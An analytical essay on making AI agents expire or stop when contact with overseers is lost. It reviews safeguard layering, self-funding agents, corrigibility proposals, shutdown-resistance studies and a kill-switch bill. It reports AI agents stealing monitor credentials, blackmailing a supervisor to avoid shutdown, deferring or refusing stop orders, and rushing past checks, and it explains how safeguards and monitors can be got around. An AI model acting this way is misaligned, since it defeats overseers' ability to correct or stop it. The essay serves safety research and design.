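Abuse is harder to prevent, because the organisations that hold the keys might misuse them together. A government could refuse licences to a rival country in a trade dispute. Ansari therefore considers remote disablement politically speculative as well as technically unready. Such distrust already exists. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reports that China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors. NVIDIA denied it,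 and Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* reports that the company said its later location software had no kill switch either. A licence that many governments had to approve might be more acceptable, but nobody has worked out the details.

Even a perfect chip licence could not stop one agent without stopping everything else on the chip, including other customers' work. If a data centre's licences renew automatically, a forgotten agent there will run as long as the chips do. Licences are much better suited to stopping the use of stolen model weights on smuggled chips, where nobody with authority would want any of the work to continue.

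### Why the layers must differ

Several layers of protection may be no better than one if the same fault disables them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Suppose a timer fails 10% of the time and its backup fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 case in 1,000, which is the limit for mines in Amended Protocol II. Now suppose that 5% of the timer's failures have a cause that also disables the backup. In the other 95%, the backup still fails 1% of the time:

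P(both fail) = 0.10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.00595

This is about 6 in 1,000, or six times the original figure. A better backup would barely help, because even one that never failed by itself would leave a joint rate of 5 in 1,000. Adding a second backup that fails 1% of the time would also barely help if the shared cause disabled it too. But if its failures were independent of the other two, the rate would fall to about 6 in 100,000.

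To find shared failures, a tester has to check what the backup did in cases where the timer failed. The tester would need about 59 such cases, from around 590 trials, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one shared failure.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own models shows how large this effect can be. Axios describes a test that ran 40 simulated attacks against the monitoring, ten times each. It caught 8 attacks every time, 12 only some of the time and 20 never, so it caught at least 23% of all attempts. If the misses had been independent, ten tries at that rate would have left only about 3 attacks undetected. Whatever hid most of the 20 attacks once presumably hid them every time, so running the same monitor again was a poor backup.

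An AI agent's safeguards are most likely to fail together because they share a password, a clock or a cloud account. An agent with administrator rights on a machine can switch off both the timer in its own software and a separate program on that machine that checks the timer, so the two are not independent layers. The risk is greater if the agent is trying to keep running, because it will look for the one weakness that gets it past several safeguards. In OpenAI's test, agents obtained credentials for the sensors of the tool that was monitoring them.

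A bank's spending limit is a better backup for a software timer, because another company enforces it with its own computers, clock and passwords. Petrie applies the same principle within a single chip. Some security blocks would use different encryption methods, some would work without random numbers, and some would use no encryption at all, so that one discovery would not defeat them all.

### Money as the agent's battery

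A mine's battery runs down even if the timer fails, which makes it a good backup. An agent's nearest equivalent is its need for paid computing. If the timer fails and the overseer disappears, the agent should still stop when the money runs out.

Suppose someone leaves an agent with a prepaid balance of $500 and it costs $1 an hour to run. The time it has left is

Time left = balance / (hourly cost − hourly income)

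Suppose an agent has $500 and costs $1 an hour to run. With no income, it stops after 500 hours, or about three weeks. If it earns 90 cents an hour, it lasts 5,000 hours, or about seven months. If it earns $1 an hour, it never has to stop. An agent may therefore be able to extend its own running time, unlike a mine, which cannot recharge its battery.

The comparison with a mine's battery is imperfect even for agents that earn nothing. The battery drains while the mine waits, but an idle agent may cost almost nothing to keep, and its owner's bank may pay the bills automatically for years. A flat battery also disables a mine permanently, whereas an agent that runs out of money can start again if somebody tops up its account. For a dependable backup, an overseer should give each agent a fixed balance that neither the agent nor an automatic payment can refill, and delete the agent when the balance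 is gone.

### Agents that earn their own upkeep

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine what happens when the battery can recharge. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains the resources for its own operation, and plans and acts without needing continued human involvement. It would earn money, use the money to copy itself to new machines, and change its own methods and code as conditions changed. They describe four levels:

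- At level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing, and can stop the agent by withdrawing them.
- At level 2, the agent pays its own way but depends on one host, which can shut it down however much money it has.
- At level 3, the agent starts new copies faster than others can shut the old ones down.
- At level 4, it also adapts its tools and strategies when companies try to block it.

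To reach level 2, an agent needs an expected income at least equal to what it spends on tools, servers, transaction fees, failed attempts and running the model. It must also be able to hold money. Banks ask for proof of identity, but anyone with the right digital key can control a cryptocurrency wallet, and some sellers of AI models and computing accept cryptocurrency.

The main obstacle to an agent supporting itself is earning enough money, and that obstacle is shrinking. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues cited a success rate of 2.5% for leading agents on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The test does not deduct running costs, so an agent with a high score might still be unable to support itself. But in some kinds of work, the gap between earnings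 and running costs may be small. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $1.19 an hour. They also cite a different system, a model that costs about $1 an hour to run. The agent would have other bills too, but the figures are close enough to take seriously the possibility that an agent could support itself.

Copying itself only partly protects an agent from shutdown. If every copy rents the same commercial model, the provider can stop them all at once by refusing to serve them, a common-cause failure that helps the overseer. To avoid it, the agents would need stolen or openly published weights that they could run on any rented machine.

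Some experimental agents already have their own cryptocurrency wallets. Truth Terminal, a chatbot, has one along with a social media account. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, hosts agents that also issue cryptocurrency tokens to pay for their upkeep and create successor agents. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, cite a study of Spore.fun that recorded some agents dying out under market pressure, so lack of money still stops some of these agents. Qu and colleagues add that most such agents depend on a single source of income, usually tokens whose value rests on internet jokes, and that a change in one platform's rules could ruin them.

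In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes markets in which agents buy computing and electricity with their own earnings, without a human handling the payments. Xu presents this as freeing agents from their dependence on people, but that dependence also stops an abandoned agent once people no longer pay for its resources.

### Agents without owners

An agent that pays its own bills can keep running after its owner dies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* explores this through a design fiction, a document invented from the future to test an idea. In this case it is a draft technical standard dated 2035 that requires every agent on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls) to have a human owner and a named heir. When the owner dies, the agent passes to the heir or to a new owner chosen by vote.

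Hu and Fangting then look for ways to defeat their own rule. Criminals could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take over the owner's agents. In the last step, an agent buys false identity papers, hires people to pass the physical checks and registers an invented human as its owner, so the paperwork is complete but nobody can be held responsible. These scenarios expose a weakness in any rule that accepts a registered name as proof of an overseer, though they are not evidence about what agents will do.

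Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not leave their developers' computers, but Ball expects later ones to do so. He argues that no safety method can be imposed on every AI company in the world, and says he has met people, some with considerable resources, who plan to release self-sovereign agents. The only natural limit he sees on the number of these agents is the cost of computing.

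Ball opposes a complete ban, because agents shut out of lawful work would turn to crime to pay for their computing. He would instead give every agent a permanent identifier, like a Social Security number. Most identifiers would lead to a responsible person. Agents with no such person could trade if they obeyed the law. If they committed crimes, they would lose access to legitimate services and have their assets frozen. He would restrict all ownerless agents from buying property or operating heavy machinery.

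His case for inevitability is good evidence that somebody will try to release such agents, but weaker evidence of how many would survive. A reader replied to the essay that inevitability is an excuse for companies that could stop building dangerous systems. Qu and colleagues also doubt that central control can prevent these agents altogether, but accept that it can make them rarer. That matters because a hundred stray agents are far easier to deal with than a million.

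Ball's argument against a ban, which compares it to the War on Drugs, also has a weakness. Drug users still want drugs after a ban, whereas an agent that cannot get computing stops running. A rule against selling computing to ownerless agents would therefore make use of their one natural limit, which is their need for computing. Ball is right that the rule would not stop them all, because some sellers would break it and some agents would steal computing. But his scheme would let a lawful agent earn enough to keep running indefinitely, and the most dangerous agents could avoid registering or invent an owner.

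Identifiers would still help trace harm, and they would work better if they expired. If each registration lapsed after a year unless an identifiable person renewed it and accepted liability, an abandoned agent would lose access to banks and cloud providers even if it had plenty of money. A false owner could also renew, but would have to pass the checks every year.

### Models that anyone can download

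Expiry is weakest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. A developer can add a timer to the software that comes with the model, but a user can delete it. A user can also retrain the model to ignore any limit it has learned. The developer may put an end date in the licence, but the model will still run after that date. Withdrawing the model later does not affect the copies that people already have.

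A developer could publish encrypted weights that run only on protected hardware with a current key. The 2023 demonstration on an Intel processor suggests something like this is possible. But people choose open models largely because they can run and change them without asking permission, and the protection would end as soon as somebody extracted the weights.

The outer layers can still limit an agent built on an open model, because its bank access can expire, its rented server can shut down at the end of the month, and its prepaid balance can run out whichever model it uses. These limits work well against an agent that needs other people's services, but much less well against one on its owner's computer, where the only running cost is electricity. Chip licences could eventually apply to that computer, but only if it had one of the new chips, and CNAS would largely exempt consumer hardware.

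Ball argues that banning open models would not prevent self-sovereign agents, and that people may need more open models to defend themselves. That may be true of models already in circulation. But with a new model, the developer's last chance to set an expiry that users cannot remove is when it decides whether to publish the weights.

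## Whether agents accept being shut down or expiring

A mine's timer runs the same way whether or not the mine has served its purpose, but an AI agent can read its expiry date in its instructions, predict what work will be unfinished by then and act on that prediction. An overseer can enforce the date from outside the model, but this is more likely to work if the agent isn't looking for a way around it.

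### Why an agent might avoid its expiry

Most goals are easier for an agent to reach if it keeps running. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent has a reason to avoid being shut down if it has a task and can notice that stopping would leave the task undone, even if it does not fear death or value its own existence.

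For an agent with a deadline, the benefit of avoiding it is

Gain = (chance of finishing without the deadline − chance of finishing with it) × value of finishing − cost of avoiding the deadline

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of finishing a report before it expires on Friday, and would have a 90% chance if it ran until Monday. If its goal assigns 100 points to a finished report, running until Monday raises its expected score by 30 points. It would stop on Friday only if extending its run would lose it more points than that, or if its goal also gave enough weight to respecting the limit.

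The agent could also rush by skipping its checks. This might raise its chance of finishing by Friday to 80%, and the timer would not detect the skipped checks because the agent would still stop on time. The agent could also try to get more time by asking for a longer lease, misleading whoever grants one, or stealing the key. Or it could leave the work to a successor, as one agent in OpenAI's test did.

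A known deadline gives an agent time to prepare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The threat made sense only because the supervisor could cancel. One advantage of a fixed expiry date over a lease is that if nobody can extend the date, the agent has nobody to blackmail.

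*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how an agent rewarded for steps towards shutting down may learn to value the steps themselves, and could then stay on indefinitely to take more of them. For example, an agent rewarded for saving files and closing accounts might never finish tidying up. This risk is theoretical, but it is another reason to put a hard time limit on winding down.

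Thorstad thinks people read too much into the general argument. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, so staying on can help with one goal without being the best choice overall. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to a mathematical version of the argument. Even if most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, we can infer little from that about how an agent with one particular goal will behave.

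These are good objections to the conclusion Thorstad considers, that agents would resist shutdown even while causing an existential catastrophe. Expiry must also handle much smaller failures, such as a coding agent that keeps running an hour past its deadline to finish a repair. Such an agent might respect people's wishes in general and still misjudge how much this deadline matters to them.

### Making an agent indifferent to its off-switch

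Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem in 2015 under the name "corrigibility". In Thorstad's summary, a corrigible agent meets four conditions:

- It tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

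The condition about repairs matters most after a loss of contact, because nobody else may be able to fix a broken timer.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, describe utility indifference, an approach that Soares and colleagues developed. The agent has ordinary goals until somebody presses a shutdown button, and then it values only shutting down. Designers weight the ordinary goals and the shutdown goal so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button.

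An agent that expects 100 points from continuing has a reason to stop people from pressing its shutdown button if shutting down is worth 80 points, and a reason to trick someone into pressing it if shutting down is worth 120. It is indifferent only when shutting down is worth exactly as much as continuing, and the value of continuing changes as the work goes on. Goldstein and Robinson think an agent this precisely balanced would be considerably harder to build than one with a single goal. An indifferent agent might also create sub-agents that are not indifferent.

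If nobody is present to press the button, an indifferent agent continues to pursue its ordinary goals. Designers could have a clock press the button instead. The agent would be indifferent to its expiry and have no reason to tamper with the clock. But it would also have no reason to repair the clock if it stopped, so indifference alone does not meet the condition about repairs.

### Waiting for an overseer's approval

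The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, offers a reason for an agent to leave its off-switch alone. An agent considering an action can take it, switch itself off, or wait for an overseer to approve the action or switch the agent off. The agent and the overseer want the same result, but only the overseer knows whether the action would be good.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 points and a 40% chance that it costs 10:

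Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switch off: 0

Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the overseer stops only the bad actions. This assumes that the agent and the overseer have the same goal, that the overseer is well informed and rational, and that getting approval loses no points. In this example, the agent would act at once if waiting for a reply lost more than 4 points.

Without an overseer, the agent cannot get approval, so it has to choose between acting, which is worth 2 points on average, and switching off, which is worth nothing. It acts, despite the 40% chance of harm. The off-switch game therefore gives an agent no general reason to stop when it loses contact, which is when an expiry is most useful.

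Garber and colleagues studied a version in which the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer has an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which system its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Computer | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
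|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the person does best by approving the code only on a new system, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 point. If the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best plan for both of them therefore includes bypassing a perfectly rational overseer. If the person were absent, running new code would average 0 points, so this AI would have no reason to prefer not running it, even though new code would crash an old computer.

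Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or letting the AI send more messages, can make the AI defer less. In some of their examples, one extra possible message changes the best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. A best policy in which the AI always defers is guaranteed to exist only if the AI can pass on everything it has observed. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a slightly better link will make an agent slightly more willing to defer. The results concern a single decision by an ideally rational pair, so they don't show how often such effects will occur.

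### Having no preference about how long to run

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) is about designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. According to the abstract of an earlier version, more patient agents will sacrifice more. This is a problem for long-running agents, which have to be patient to be useful.

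One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the shutdown button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad replies that a real shutdown usually comes with a request. A dog that would like to eat something off the pavement may still drop it when told to. A request is also evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would not want to defy them.

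Avoiding harm is a weaker reason to accept an expiry than to accept a shutdown order. A timer set on Monday to end on Friday will run out whether the agent is doing well or badly, so the agent learns nothing about danger when it does. Respecting people's wishes is still a reason to accept the expiry, because the overseer chose the date. But an agent that respects orders mainly as warnings would have little reason to respect a timer.

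Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories, or complete runs, of the same length. Such an agent prefers a good two-hour run to a bad two-hour run, but has no preference between a two-hour run and a five-hour run, so it has no motive to try to prolong its run.

Thorstad describes a test of this idea by Cullen and colleagues (2026). Simulated agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could make the game longer by moving onto a button. The training rewarded them for choosing each available length equally often, which the researchers measured as

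Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

When a game has two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time gets the maximum score of 1, while one that always chooses the longer game scores 0. The trained agents scored close to 1 and collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

Thorstad objects that neutrality wastes opportunities. If the short game yields 1 coin and the long one 10, an ordinary agent collects 10, while a neutral one averages 5.5. The loss has no upper limit, because the longer game could contain any number of coins. This loss is serious if the overseer wants the agent to continue, but it matters much less under an expiry, because the overseer does not want the agent to take the extra time.

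Of the main proposals, this one is the best suited to an absent overseer, because nobody has to press anything and the agent has no reason to steal a renewal key. But a perfectly neutral agent would extend the two-length game half the time, and an overseer wants an agent never to extend its own lease, so the power to renew would still have to be out of the agent's reach. The agent also has preferences between runs of the same length, so among runs that end on Friday, it could still prefer one in which it rushes or leaves a script to finish the job.

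### Agents that seek their own shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down, with obstacles in its way so that it does useful work first. For example, its owners could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code, and offer access in return for completed tasks. If the AI learned to break codes, it would open the safe and shut itself down instead of using the skill against people, a safeguard that could work even with nobody watching.

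The main objection to an AI that wants to be shut down is that it might manipulate or threaten people until they shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which makes the AI wait for what it wants while leaving it too little computing power to cause trouble. Training could also produce an AI that values pressing the shutdown button instead of the shutdown itself. That AI would have a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it.

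They also warn that an AI seeking a temporary shutdown may first set up defences to stop people from disabling it permanently. This is a problem for leases because an agent whose lease has lapsed may expect somebody to revive it, whereas an agent that expires permanently has less to protect.

If the overseer disappears, nobody can give the agent access to the shutdown button in return for finished work. The agent could then shut down only by getting past the obstacles to the button, perhaps by hacking. A fixed expiry date would avoid this, but it would also remove the agent's reason to work, since it could reach its goal of shutdown by waiting. The overseer could offer an earlier shutdown for finishing the task, but this would motivate only an agent that preferred to stop sooner.

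Goldstein and Robinson mention the simpler option of putting the deadline in the goal itself. An agent whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips before 2024 has nothing more to gain once 2024 begins, whether or not anyone is there to stop it. But it might continue if it was unsure of the date, and it would have a strong reason to rush as the deadline approached.

People can also be reluctant to shut an AI down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) notes that they may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits. An expiry reduces this problem because the AI stops unless someone decides to renew it, although the same temptation could lead that person to approve every renewal.

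### Writing the time limit into a model's rules

AI companies also train models to follow written rules. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires every agent's task to have an agreed scope with a shutdown timer. When the time is up, the model must stop until someone confirms a new scope. Any sub-agents must keep to the same scope and obey later orders to stop work. The model may not adopt self-preservation, evading shutdown or collecting credentials as goals of its own.

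Such a rule could work without an overseer, because the agent needs only the rule and the correct time. It also covers sub-agents, which Thornley's proposal alone does not. OpenAI suggests recording the latest permitted time and maximum cost in a standard format so that the platform can enforce them too. That is sensible, because agents may not follow a written rule. About eight months later, agents in OpenAI's own test stole credentials. OpenAI promises compliance only for its public models, but a few of the agents ran on one.

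### The dispute over Palisade's experiments

The best-known early experiments on shutdown resistance came from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. According to Thorstad, they gave 13 models maths problems to fetch one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88–95% of runs.

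Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate at which they resisted shutdown to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction specified that the model should comply even if shutdown interrupted its task, but fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

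Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, thought the instructions were still unclear. When they told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by continuing to use the same command, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they said the model was being shut down because a more capable system would replace it. Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied only one task, in which continuing did no serious harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4.

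The DeepMind result is good evidence that confusion explains much of the behaviour, but the behaviour can still be harmful because users will often give agents unclear instructions. An overseer should therefore state at the start that the time limit outranks the task, and explain exactly how to stop. This is especially important for an agent that may lose contact, because nobody can clarify its instructions after that.

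### ShutdownMod

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *ShutdownMod*. They used recordings of agents at work on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs to fix; Terminal-Bench 2, which has command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, which contains recordings of developers working with a coding agent. They cut each recording off at ten different points, added each of six messages telling the agent to stop in turn, and recorded how seven models replied, for a total of 63,000 tests.

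The six messages were:

- a direct order to stop
- an emergency halt from a human overseer
- a notice that an urgent incident needed the agent's computing resources
- a shutdown signal from a scheduling program
- a notice that the team had cancelled the task
- a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it could process, with an order to stop

A model could stop, defer, refuse, or first ask for the message's digital signature to be checked. Deferring, refusing or continuing the task counted as non-compliance. Empty or badly formatted replies were counted separately. Overall, non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

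The researchers had previously run a smaller version without signature checks, with about 300 replies per model on each of two collections. They also tested whether agents would wrongly stop, by hiding 32 fake stop requests per model in files and data that the agents read during their tasks.

| Model | SWE-bench, with checks | Terminal-Bench, with checks | SWE-chat, with checks | SWE-bench, no checks | Terminal-Bench, no checks | Fake requests obeyed |
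|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 11.0% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
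| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The table exaggerates the effect of removing the checks, because ignored requests were counted as non-compliance only in the runs without them. It is fairer to count every reply that did not stop as non-compliance in both versions. On Terminal-Bench, removing the checks then raises the non-compliance rate from 6.1% to 23.0% for Fable 5 and from 26.1% to 47.5% for Qwen, but lowers it from 28.5% to 6.7% for DeepSeek. Most models still did clearly worse on Terminal-Bench when they had no way to check who sent the message.

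An agent may not comply with a request even when it knows the request is genuine. In SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant replies came after a successful signature check. Kimi, for example, confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then deferred it because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted".

### Unfinished work and budget warnings

The scheduled shutdown is the closest of the six messages to an expiry. It had the highest non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench with signature checks, at 6.4%. In SWE-chat, about 70% of the classifiable non-compliant replies to it put the task first. The cancellation notice had the lowest non-compliance rate in all three collections, at 1.1% or less.

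This fits the theory that agents resist shutdown in order to finish their work, because a cancelled task leaves nothing worth finishing. The messages also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But overseers could easily try the idea by telling agents in advance that nobody will use work done after the expiry date.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents comply less when their work is nearly finished. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last, and models more often said that they were almost done. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% near the middle and then fell to 1.9%.

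Without signature checks, agents failed to comply with the token-budget warning most often, at 20.6% on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench. Fable 5 failed to stop in 70% of its Terminal-Bench tests with this message. Agents failed to comply with the emergency halt from a human overseer least often, at 0.9% on SWE-bench and 3.1% on Terminal-Bench.

Some models treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry. In one reply, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Such replies were rare. Judging by the percentages, there were about 15 in the 63,000 tests, all in response to the budget warning. Biyani and colleagues classified reasons only in the runs with signature checks, so hurrying may not explain the high rates in the runs without them.

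The warning was also ambiguous, because an agent that has used 95% of its budget still has 5% left. An overseer who tells an agent how much time or money it has left should also say what to use it for, such as saving files.

### Stopping too easily

The models that complied most often with genuine requests to stop also tended to obey more fake ones. Without signature checks, Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.6 Sol had some of the lowest non-compliance rates and obeyed the most fake requests. Qwen obeyed no fake requests but ignored or resisted nearly half of the genuine ones on Terminal-Bench. The exact ranking is uncertain because each model received only 32 fake requests.

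Claude Sonnet 5 may show the same trade-off. It never shut down life support in Habdank's simulated lunar base, but it failed to comply in 44% of SWE-bench tasks when Biyani and colleagues gave it a direct order to stop without signature checks. Fifteen of the 19 models in that smaller test failed to comply in 10% of tasks or fewer.

An expiry that depends on a message has the same weakness, since an attacker could plant a false expiry notice. The overseer can avoid this by putting the expiry date in the agent's signed initial instructions and giving the agent a trusted clock. The agent could then ignore any later message about the time except a signed renewal.

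### How much the tests prove

Gemini stopped in practically all of its 2,994 usable SWE-chat tests. That is about the number of trials needed to show that a system meets the mine standard's limit of 1 failure in 1,000, but these tests were not independent because they came from only 50 sessions with the same six messages. If each session counts as one trial, 50 trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence.

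Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failure. *ShutdownMod* counts a reply as non-compliant if it accepts the shutdown but uses the "defer" command. Such replies made up 18.5% of the non-compliant replies that researchers classified in SWE-chat. By contrast, a scoring guide in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) does not count a cooperative offer to finish tasks or export data as resistance, though it counts an attempt to postpone the shutdown. For an expiry, the overseer could settle the question by setting a wind-down period in advance. Saving files during that period would count as compliance, and anything the agent did after it would count as a failure.

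Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models rated how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Their ratings averaged 0.95 or more for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench once the stop request was included, and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Genuine transcripts in a separate collection averaged 0.81, so SWE-chat looked about as natural as real use. These ratings do not show whether the tested models noticed they were being tested.

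The tests were replays, and the researchers blocked any further work on the tasks. A model that chose to stop had only given the right answer, since there was no running program to shut down. All the tasks involved software, and the models could not prevent the request from being sent. The results also provide little evidence about agents with hidden goals from training, and such agents might resist more.

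*ShutdownMod* tests how agents respond to shutdown requests, but an agent that has lost contact gets no message when its time runs out. This is the paper's most important limitation as evidence about expiry. A language model has no clock of its own, so it has to check the time during a long task. If it doesn't, it could run past its expiry without resisting shutdown.

Researchers could test whether agents accept expiry by giving them a two-hour limit, a reliable clock and a three-hour task in a closed environment. After one hour, the researchers would cut the link to the overseer without warning. The agents would still be able to continue past the limit, so stopping would be their own choice. The researchers would record whether each agent checked the clock, rushed, looked for a way to renew its permission or left a script running. A second group of agents would also get a signed reminder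 at two hours. If this group stopped much more often than the first, forgetting the time would explain most of the overstaying, and an automatic reminder on the agent's own machine could fix much of it. If both groups overstayed equally often, reminders would not help, and the overseer would have to rely on limits outside the model.

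## What laws and standards ask of AI agents

Laws and bills on AI agents mostly require a shutdown switch that somebody can press, and they seldom require a built-in expiry. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a U.S. bill, is a detailed example. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), they were responding to the attack on Hugging Face and to the government's "awkward" use of an export law to shut down two Anthropic models.

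By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If Congress doesn't, he will be well placed to reintroduce it, because Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest House post and will control the House next term.

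### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The 13 July text of the U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. The bill applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It exempts systems for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

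Each company would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop running the model
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The term includes interference with a lawful shutdown order, a system hiding its actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also includes loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

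After such an incident, the secretary could order the company to use any of the four abilities, in proportion to the incident. The company would have to act "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, notify users and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. It could also go to court within 60 days.

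The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earned $500 million a year from its model would make about $1.4 million a day, less than either penalty. One that earned $20 billion a year would make about $55 million a day and could afford to defy an order for some time, although the government could also sue.

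The secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules. The rules could provide for gradual measures, such as slowing a system down or moving work to a backup. But the bill does not require the secretary to consider this risk when issuing emergency orders, which need only be proportionate to the incident. A hospital that relied on the model could therefore lose it before anyone had considered the consequences. Congress could fix this by requiring the same assessment before each emergency order, with a short deadline to avoid delaying an urgent shutdown.

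The bill does not set a maximum failure rate for the switch, require regular tests of it, or require any agent to stop by itself. The Department of Homeland Security would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days. These standards could include an expiry.

### Three agents out of contact

If a customer loses the connection to an agent that runs on its developer's servers, the developer can still stop the agent, and the bill would ensure that the developer keeps that ability. This is useful, but it would not have solved the main problem in the Hugging Face attack, which was that OpenAI did not know it needed to stop its agents.

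The bill might not have applied to that attack. Broadband Breakfast points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began during a test, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. A lawyer could reply that some ran on a commercial model and that all had left the controlled environment by the time they reached Hugging Face. The outcome is uncertain because the bill does not define "other structured testing". Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exclusion once a system leaves its test environment.

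If somebody downloads an open-weight model and runs an agent on a private computer, the developer cannot shut it down. Publishing weights probably does not count as offering a hosted service, and the person running the agent earns far too little from it to fall under the bill. When updating the definitions, the secretary must consider how developers release their weights. But a broader definition would only give developers a duty they could not carry out for copies people already had.

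A large developer could suspend the account behind a forgotten agent on its servers if it had a reason to look at that account, but its duty to report an incident begins only when it becomes aware of one. It could also shut down the whole model, but that would stop every other customer's work too. A rule that agents stop after 30 days unless an identifiable person renews them would be much better, because it would stop the agent without anyone having to find it.

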